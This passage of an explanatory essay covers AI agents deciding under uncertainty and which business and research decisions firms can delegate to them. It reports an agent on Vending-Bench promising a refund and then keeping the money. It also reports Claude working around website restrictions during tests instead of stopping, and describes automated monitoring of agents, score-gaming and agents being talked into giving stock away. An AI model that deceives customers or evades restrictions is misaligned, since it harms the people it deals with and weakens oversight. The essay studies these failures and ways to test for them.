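The scoring used in training is a likely cause. If training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than saying "I don't know" only when *p* is above 75%. Developers can easily apply this penalty to questions with recorded answers, but not to forecasts about a product launch.

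A bare refusal is also of little use to a company that has to decide anyway. The agent would be more helpful if it named the missing fact and who could supply it. For example, it could say that the forecast depends on whether a regulator will class the product as a medical device, and that a lawyer could find this out in a week.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a middle course between refusing to answer and guessing. Its system makes several slightly different versions of one model, and each version assigns its own probabilities to the possible answers. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers it hasn't ruled out.

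Suppose a company asks which of three groups will buy the most.

| | Hospitals | Gyms | Schools | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions mostly agree | 55–70% | 20–30% | 5–15% | hospitals |
| Versions disagree | 40–65% | 30–50% | 5–10% | hospitals or gyms |

In the second case, the company knows it should run a trial with hospitals and gyms and can leave out schools. But the versions may share mistakes, and they can't assign a probability to a group of buyers that nobody listed.

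### When more thought makes things worse

An agent with little evidence might try to compensate by thinking longer. Bogdan argues that this backfires when the agent can't tell which of its considerations are reliable. Suppose an agent follows one clue that points to the right choice 80% of the time. If it thinks of two more clues, each right only 55% of the time, and goes with the majority, it is right 70% of the time. The agent would give the weaker clues less weight if it knew which they were, but under Knightian uncertainty it often can't know.

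Bogdan tested how reasoning length affects accuracy by giving seven models 45 questions, some Knightian and some with definite answers. The Knightian questions included one-off forecasts, invented scenarios, moral dilemmas and dealings with unpredictable opponents. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the Knightian questions by 17.3 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5), but not on those with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable medium-to-large models, less certain in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest.

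Accuracy is an awkward measure for such questions. One of Bogdan's examples asks how to decide which of two patients should get the only ventilator, and reasonable people disagree about that. A model that reasons at length and then hedges may lose marks for an honest answer. The result is a reason for a company to compare short and long reasoning on its own past decisions, rather than to forbid long reasoning.

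### Learning by trying

Agents do better when they can act and see the results. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) compared five models with 360 people. In one task, players repeatedly drew cards from four decks without knowing the payoffs. Two decks gave bigger rewards at first but lost money in the long run. All five models learned to avoid those decks better than people did, and four performed nearly as well as standard algorithms designed for such problems. So models can handle unknown odds well if feedback is quick and the decks don't change.

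The models were less good at matching their bets to the odds. In a second task, players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on the colour of the one that hid a coin. When the split was six to four, people typically bet about a quarter of what they could, and they bet much more as the split became more uneven. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the split, and they got the highest scores.

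A company that copied them with its own money would soon be ruined. If it staked 90% of its capital on every even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, its capital would grow by 18% a round on average, but only because of a few extremely lucky runs. In a typical long run, it would lose about 41% a round, whereas staking 20% would gain about 2%. Staking 90% is reasonable when the chance of winning is 90%, where it typically gains about 42% a round. When the odds are unknown, a company has even more reason to keep its stakes small until it has learned something about them.

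In both tasks, the players knew their goal. ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to François Chollet's ARC puzzles, puts an agent in a small video game without explaining the rules or the goal. It then compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need. The agent has to use some of its moves to find out what its actions do. This comes closer to unawareness than any card game, although the agent can still rely on the game having a goal and fixed rules.

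### Eight years in the battery business

Strategy is harder still, because results may take years to appear and early mistakes limit later choices. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested this with Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use for teaching. The player runs a battery maker for eight years. At first, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new technology, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest.

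Each year the model received sales figures, customer preferences and market news. It replied with 14 numbers for sales forecasts, prices and research spending, and explained its strategy. Research spending could not exceed 3% of forecast revenue. In about the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the old battery. Supercapacitors can then provide much of the growth, but only after several years of well-aimed research. Spending too little on them leaves the company with a declining business, and spending too much too early uses up the profits that pay for the research. The company dismisses a player who misses a sales forecast by half, falls more than 20% short for over three years, or loses money three years in a row.

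Models may have been trained on text about the Back Bay Battery simulation, so Allen and McDonald changed the names of the company, products and customers and rewrote the introduction. They checked the disguise on six models. Four described the simulation accurately when asked about it by name, but none gave any relevant advice when asked about the disguised version.

The study compared 21 commercial models and 13 open ones with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from supercapacitors. Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the students. By early 2025 several models beat the students' average, with o3-mini scoring highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The trend then reversed, and GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below the students' average, as did Claude Opus 4.5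 and Gemini 3 in tests in December 2025.

These later models earned good profits from the old battery but neglected the new one. GPT-5 explained one decision as "Pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times" (QSC was the disguised name for supercapacitors). The company also tended to dismiss these models sooner, but that doesn't fully explain the neglect, because GPT-5 and o3 showed the same pattern in an easier version without dismissals.

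Allen and McDonald conclude that the newest models were surprisingly weak at managing strategic uncertainty. Some of the decline is due to the scoring. The instructions didn't say what to aim for, and a model that aimed for profit lost marks on the other two measures, revenue and the new technology. Suppose a cautious player scores 0.9 on profit, 0.4 on revenue and 0.2 on the new technology, while a balanced player scores 0.6 on each. With equal weights, the balanced player wins by 0.6 to 0.5. If profit counts for 70% and the others for 15% each, the cautious player wins by 0.72 to 0.6.

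A second experiment suggests that the score does not explain everything. When Allen and McDonald told the models to emphasise the new technology, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly. Models like o3-mini, which had done best without this instruction, spent so heavily on supercapacitors that they lost money and were fired. A good manager would not bankrupt a company because of one added instruction, so the earlier success of these models may have been fragile.

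The simulation also has only one future, in which supercapacitors take off for players who invest well. Suppose investing would earn $100 million if a new technology took off and $20 million if it didn't, while staying with the old one would earn $50 million. Investing is better on average if the chance of success is above 37.5%. A test in which the technology can always succeed doesn't show whether a model estimates that chance well or simply favors new technology. Allen and McDonald suggest building families of simulations that vary such conditions. These should include some in which the promising new technology fails.

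The students also had an advantage because their course covered disruptive technologies. All the models are now at least a year old, so the decline is weak evidence of how current ones would do. But scores on science questions and chat stopped predicting scores on this task, and that finding should last.

### Surviving a shock

An earlier simulation produced a different failure. In *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, a 2024 *Harvard Business Review* article, Mudassir, Munir and colleagues had GPT-4o and 344 people run a simulated car company. GPT-4o did better than the people on most measures, but the virtual board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students. GPT-4o responded poorly to sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic.

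A cash reserve can protect a company much as dormant seeds protect a plant. Suppose one company grows by 20% a year but a shock would destroy it, while another holds cash in reserve, grows by 12% a year and would survive. If the chance of a shock is 10% a year, the first company has a 43% chance of lasting eight years. Its average value by then is 1.9 times its starting value, against 2.5 times for the cautious company. The reserve gives the better average whenever the yearly chance of a shock is above about 7%, so an agent can see a case for holding one without knowing the exact odds.

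GPT-4o is an old model, and later ones may handle shocks better. But the usual test, an agent's average score over a fixed period, would still favor the first strategy if no shock occurred in that period.

### Running a shop

Agents that run a shop face smaller shocks, but they have to keep track of their own actions for months. In Vending-Bench, from the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Backlund and Petersson reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, starting with $500, averaged $2,218 at the end of its five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. The model's worst run ended with $476. Agents sometimes assumed that a delivery had arrived when checking the stock would have shown it hadn't, and they rarely recovered.

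Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's office, in an experiment called Project Vend. In the first phase, in 2025, the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. It had the information it needed, or could have looked it up, but it tended to agree to customers' requests. A second phase, with newer models and better tools, went much better. One of the most useful changes was a rule that the agent must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

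A more skilled agent showed a different problem. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about $8,000 in a later version of Vending-Bench, a record at the time. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Among other things, it promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money, which more careful cost checks would not have prevented.

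### Skill and restraint

An agent can also be unsure what it is allowed to do. Its instructions may not cover a situation, or a restriction may block the obvious way to finish a task. It could stop and ask, which usually causes only a short delay. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

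Companies often want an agent to work around obstacles, for example by finding another supplier when the first has run out. The agent needs much the same ability to find another way into a website that has refused it access. But the website's block is deliberate, and the agent may fail to recognise this, or may recognise it and carry on.

An agent that fails to recognise a restriction lacks skill, and clearer instructions or more training on similar cases should help. If it recognises the restriction but carries on, it lacks restraint and needs training that rewards stopping. Until that training works, the company has to rely on limits that the agent can't remove. For example, the company could withhold the password to its bank account rather than tell the agent not to use it.

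A lack of restraint can do more harm in a more capable model. Suppose an agent is willing to evade a restriction in 20% of cases. If it can find a way around the restriction only 5% of the time, it will succeed in 1% of cases. If a newer model is equally willing but can find a way 60% of the time, it will succeed in 12%.

A company can test whether its agent misunderstands the rules or knowingly breaks them. It could give the agent a task in a simulated office, block the permitted route and leave a forbidden one open. In separate runs, it would show the agent the same situation and ask whether the forbidden route is allowed. An agent that answers incorrectly needs clearer rules. If it answers correctly but still takes the forbidden route during the task, explaining the rules again is unlikely to help. The company should also include cases where the rules are unclear and count how often the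 agent asks what to do, since an agent that never breaks a stated rule may still act without asking when no rule covers the situation.

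## Which strategic and research decisions could be delegated, and on what terms

Companies usually give people authority in stages. A graduate prepares reports, then recommends decisions, then runs a small unit, and very few people run the whole company. Csaszar, Lee, Zemsky and Zenger (2026) describe delegation to AI in the same way in the essay that opens the journal issue on whether AI can do strategy. They rank the difficulty of a decision and an agent's authority over it on separate scales.

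### Two ladders

The first ladder extends one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It ranks decisions by the causal reasoning they require.

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if this continues? | Hiring staff to match a sales trend |
| 2 | What happens if we do something familiar? | Spending more on marketing |
| 3 | What would happen if we did something new to us? | Apple designing laptop chips after designing its own phone chips |
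| 4 | What new causal model would make this goal possible? | Sam Walton arranging Walmart's stores to solve a supply problem |

A shop might notice that people who buy toothpaste often also buy floss, which is enough for a level 1 forecast. Whether moving the floss next to the toothpaste would increase floss sales is a level 2 question.

The second ladder has four tiers of authority. An agent at the first tier gathers and summarizes information, like an analyst. At the second, it recommends options within a frame people have set. At the third, it makes recurring decisions within fixed limits, like the manager of a unit. At the fourth, it proposes or carries out major commitments, like a chief executive.

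The tier a decision belongs on depends on how soon a mistake would be discovered, not only on how easy the decision is. An airline might let software change its fares all day but not let it order planes, although both decisions depend on a forecast of demand, because the airline learns within days whether a fare was too high but may take ten years to learn that it bought too many planes.

### What a company needs before it delegates

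Csaszar, Lee, Zemsky and Zenger give four conditions for moving an agent up the second ladder. Somebody must be able to score its decisions credibly and often. Its losses must be limited by a budget or by the ability to reverse course. The company must be able to define a good result without inviting the agent to game the definition. Somebody must be responsible for the outcome and able to audit what the agent did.

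They therefore expect AI to enter strategy "where its performance is most measurable", rather than where the reasoning is deepest. Their precedent is financial trading, where competition quickly pushed firms to hand decisions to programs once a trusted measure showed that the programs traded better than people.

Trading also shows why delegated decisions need a limit on losses as well as measurable results. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out a flood of orders, and with nothing in place to limit the loss, the firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes.

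Felin could answer that when a decision is easy to score, every rival can automate it too, so a company gains little lasting advantage by delegating it. Managers may also come to favour work that earns their agents a good score, such as improving the old product every quarter instead of starting a new one. Townsend and colleagues could add that an agent's track record is evidence only about the conditions in which the agent earned it.

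Csaszar, Lee, Zemsky and Zenger concede some of this. They think causal models may be essential where rivals react and conditions change, and they say nobody yet knows whether agents will need humanlike causal reasoning to perform well. They are also mainly predicting where companies will delegate, which may differ from where companies should delegate.

The conditions give quite different answers for three decisions that a company or laboratory might face.

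| Condition | Setting weekly prices | Choosing the next experiment | Entering a market that doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent scores | Every week | Within hours or months | Once, after years |
| Bounded losses | Yes, with price limits | Yes, with a budget | Large and mostly irreversible |
| A clear goal | Mostly | Yes, if people have set the problem | Often not until buyers appear |
| Somebody responsible | Product manager | Lead researcher | Directors |

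### Setting prices every week

Weekly pricing comes closest to meeting all four conditions, and an agent could do it at the third tier. The main danger is a rare but large mistake. Suppose a product costs $70 to make and normally sells for $100. If an agent lists it at $1 by mistake and 10,000 people order it, the company loses $690,000. If separate software rejected any price below $90, the same number of orders would bring a profit of at least $200,000.

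The goal needs more thought, because an agent that maximizes weekly profit might raise the price of water filters after a flood and improve its score by doing so. Sako and Hullman would want people to decide which prices are unacceptable, and to revise that decision as they see what the agent does. Townsend and colleagues would worry more about rivals' reactions and sudden changes. They would want the agent to hand control back when sales leave their usual range, because its past data may no longer apply.

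Felin has less reason to object to delegating this decision than the others, unless the price is part of the company's own theory, as it is for a luxury brand. Csaszar would delegate the decision and use the agent's record to decide whether to widen the agent's limits.

### Choosing the next experiment

An agent can reasonably choose the next experiment when each one is quick and somebody has already picked the problem. In TasteVal, the best model did this with less compute than human experts needed. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's report on its use of AI in its own research, describes another test of this skill. Models saw the record of a real research session up to the point where the researcher took a wrong turn, then proposed a next step. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Claude Mythos Preview proposed a better step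 than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

Every session in the test was taken from just before a mistake, so the test can't show how often a model would replace a good step with a worse one. Suppose researchers go wrong at 20 of every 100 decisions. A model that does better at 64% of those 20 would improve about 13 steps. If it also made more than 13 of the other 80 worse, the laboratory would do better to leave the choice to people, assuming each improved or worsened step matters equally. Testing the model on sessions that went well would show how often it makes good steps worse.

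Kirgis and colleagues found that agents also give up on good ideas too early. A laboratory could let an agent choose experiments within a fixed budget but require a researcher's agreement before the agent abandons a line of research. Csaszar would relax that rule as the agent's record improved. Felin would want the researcher's theory to determine the purpose of the experiments. Following Townsend and colleagues, a laboratory might reserve part of the budget for experiments that the agent ranks low, in case the ranking depends on assumptions that no longer hold.

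Sako would leave the choice of problem to people. Anthropic's own assessment gives her some support. According to BeInCrypto, the company cautions that Claude has not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

### Entering a market that does not exist

A decision about an unprecedented market fails most of the conditions for delegation. The directors can accept responsibility for it, but they have no similar cases to audit the agent's judgment against.

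For now, the four views all point to leaving this commitment to people, but they differ on how to use an agent beforehand. Felin and Holweg would have the founders form the theory, then adapt their software to it. Csaszar would have agents generate and score thousands of versions of the plan, but in his essay for Chatterji and colleagues he recommends keeping human oversight where stakes are high and feedback is weak. Townsend and colleagues would distrust any forecast of demand and put more effort into keeping options open. Sako and Chatterji could accept an excellent forecast and still want the directors to decide, because people will bear the loss.

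In all four cases the agent stays on the second tier, as an adviser. The company could give it more authority by changing the decision itself, for example by replacing one large entry with many small pilots.

### Twenty pilots or one entry

Consider a company that can run twenty pilots at $100,000 each, where every success returns $3 million. If each pilot succeeds with probability *p*, the expected profit in millions of dollars is

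20 × (3*p* − 0.1),

which is zero when *p* is 3.3%. The company can't lose more than $2 million. Alternatively, it can make one irreversible entry for $40 million, which returns $120 million if it succeeds. With a probability of success *q*, the expected profit is

120*q* − 40,

which is zero when *q* is 33%.

The company's best estimates of the success rates are 5% for a pilot and 40% for the entry. If it trusts them completely, the pilots have an expected profit of $1 million and the entry $8 million, so it should enter. But it may allow for a range of success rates around each estimate. The last column of the table applies the maxmin rule, which picks the option with the highest worst-case expected profit, where doing nothing is also an option.

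| Pilot success rate | Entry success rate | Expected profit from pilots | Expected profit from entry | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | $1 million | $8 million | entry |
| 4–6% | 35–45% | $0.4 to $1.6 million | $2 to $14 million | entry |
| 4–6% | 30–50% | $0.4 to $1.6 million | −$4 to $20 million | pilots |
| 1–9% | 10–70% | −$1.4 to $3.4 million | −$28 to $44 million | neither |

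The best estimates are the same in every row, so the choice changes only because the company admits more ignorance. Ellsberg's compromise, which weighs the best estimate against the worst case, gives a less drastic answer in the last row. The company should do nothing if its confidence in its estimates is below 58%, run the pilots if it is between 58% and 79%, and enter if it is above 79%.

The four views differ on what can be done with these ranges. Csaszar would try to narrow them by building a better evaluator. Felin's founder might have a theory that puts the entry's chance of success at 60%, while everyone else puts it at 20%. Townsend and colleagues would say some of the range will remain however good the evaluator is. Sako would leave the directors to decide how much weight the worst case deserves, since that depends on what the company can afford to lose.

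Another advantage of pilots is that the company can stop them early. Suppose it thinks that success rates of 1% and 9% are equally likely. If it runs the pilots one at a time and the first fifteen fail, it should stop and save the last $500,000. An agent could follow a rule like this without asking anyone.

The pilots must also be different enough to fail for different reasons. If each has an independent 5% chance of success, all twenty fail about 36% of the time. If one agent designs all of them around the same theory, they may succeed or fail together. In that case the average profit is still $1 million, but the chance of losing the whole $2 million rises to 95%.

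### Commitments that work only at full scale

Some plans cannot be usefully tested on a small scale. Suppose the new product is an exchange through which hospitals lend one another equipment. A pilot with 20 of 1,000 hospitals would include 2% of the hospitals but less than 0.04% of the pairs that might lend to each other (190 of 499,500), so most requests may go unanswered even if the full exchange would succeed.

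A failed pilot is therefore weak evidence that the full exchange would fail. Suppose a pilot succeeds 10% of the time when the full exchange would work and 5% of the time when it wouldn't. A failure then lowers the estimated chance that the full exchange would work from 40% to about 39%, still above the 33% needed to justify entry. An agent forbidden to enter without a successful pilot would reject the exchange 93% of the time.

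The company can sometimes find a small, self-contained market. If hospitals mostly borrow from others nearby, twenty hospitals in one city would make a much better pilot than twenty across the country. The company can also test parts of the plan separately. Before building a factory, it could sell handmade products at the planned factory price and accept a loss on each. This would test demand, but not whether the factory can reach the planned cost.

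Other plans can't be divided this way. A satellite network with a tenth of its satellites might leave customers without a signal for much of the day, and few would pay for that. Even a successful pilot can't show how rivals will respond to the full launch. Eventually somebody has to commit the large sum or give up the plan, and more pilots only postpone that choice.

### What Anthropic delegates

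Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision. The share was below 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of the tasks measured.

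To make the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. People would take a long time to rate so many tasks, but a company that relies on a model's account of its own contribution should check a sample by hand.

The supervision is largely automatic too. About 30,000 agents are at work on the main internal platform at any one time, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. Software screens every action before an agent takes it, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, according to IT之家, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Researchers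 also see the results of the work they assign, but nobody could read everything the agents do.

Outsiders can check only part of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

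People seem to keep more control over what to do than over how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so expertise remained useful after delegation.

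### Agents with a budget

A few firms have gone further and given agents control of whole small businesses. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that Skyfall AI, a start-up, first tried its system on the game RollerCoaster Tycoon. It then looked for a small online business to buy for up to $1 million. By November its agent, Steve, was running three such businesses. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue at one had grown by 127.7%, while revenue at another was still 3% below its level at purchase.

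These figures can't show how much Steve contributed, because nobody ran similar businesses without it for comparison. Skyfall AI announced Steve as the first AI chief executive, but according to the same announcement, a human owner still sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions, so Steve belongs on the third tier rather than the fourth.

Andon Labs, which also built Vending-Bench, gave Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, a $21,000 budget to run a café in Stockholm. Mona obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that in roughly its first month the café took $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of the budget. Some of that was the ordinary cost of opening, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu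 used. Andon Labs thinks this happened because earlier orders no longer fit in the model's context window.

Another Andon agent, Luna, runs a shop in San Francisco on Claude models. It used $100,000 to sign a lease, bargain with suppliers and hire staff, according to *World's first AI store manager*. Luna also recommended dismissing a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to Pandey in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Newspapers reported in August 2026 that Luna had fired the worker. Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote, as Stan (2026) notes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna therefore had third-tier authority over purchases but only second-tier authority over dismissals, which seems sensible because a mistaken dismissal is harder to put right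 than a mistaken order.

These experiments are a partial exception to the claim that delegation follows measurability, because the agents got their budgets before anyone had a long record of their results. But the experimenters could afford to lose the money, and this limit on losses partly made up for the missing record.

A budget doesn't always limit how much an agent can lose. An agent with $100,000 could sign a five-year lease at $5,000 a month and commit the company to $300,000. Its spending limit should therefore count everything it promises to pay, and rule out contracts that could cost more than the budget. An agent can also lose its stock without spending anything. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* journalists talked an agent running a shop into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live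 fish.

### Keeping delegation reversible

Taking authority back from an agent can be awkward. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, warns that pressure for productivity steadily pushes teams toward higher levels of delegation. It recommends a written register of what the team has delegated, at what level, why, and how well the agent has done. Teams should also be able to return work to people without anyone treating it as a failure.

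A company can take decisions back from an agent only if somebody still knows how to make them. If it dismisses its pricing staff, it can revoke the agent's authority in a minute but may need months to replace the staff. It could keep a few people in practice by having them set prices for a random tenth of its products, which would also provide a comparison for the agent's score.

A company deciding whether to delegate a task to an agent should also count the cost of checking its work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that careful monitoring of high-consequence tasks may cost so much that a person is cheaper. If an agent does a job for $1,000 and a person does it for $10,000, but checking the work costs $12,000 for the agent and $2,000 for the person, the total is $13,000 for the agent and $12,000 for the person.

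### Who answers for a loss

When Mona ordered the gloves, the café paid for them. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work, so it is important to settle beforehand who is accountable. They recommend stricter "liability firebreaks" for irreversible actions, such as financial trades, than for drafts that someone can still change.

They also warn about long chains of delegation between agents, where each agent may carry out its instructions without questioning them and a small misunderstanding can spread. One person should answer for the whole chain and have the power to stop it, like the safety lead in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues.

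*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a technical record of such arrangements. Ownership ties each agent to a responsible human, who issues a digital certificate that gives the agent particular permissions for a limited time and can be revoked early. After a loss, the record would show who had authorized the agent, but it would not recover the money, cancel a contract the agent had already signed, or show whether that person could have noticed the mistake.

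Insurance could cover some losses, for the same reason it covers fires. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a one in 1,000 chance a year of a pricing error that costs $500,000. If the errors are independent, an insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $5 million in total, or $500 a shop. If all the shops use one model with the same fault, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer would owe $5 billion in one year out of 1,000. For a market that nobody has entered before, the insurer has no past cases on which to base a premium.

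Responsibility also affects which plans people approve. If an agent recommends the $40 million entry, a manager who receives 1% of any profit and loses nothing after a failure gains by approving it, however small the chance of success. If she would lose a job worth $1 million to her after a failure, she should approve the entry only when the chance of success is above 56%, so the company would miss some worthwhile ventures. A personal loss of $400,000, 1% of the company's loss, would make her threshold 33%, the same as the company's. But this only helps if she can judge the agent's plan well enough to estimate its chance of success.
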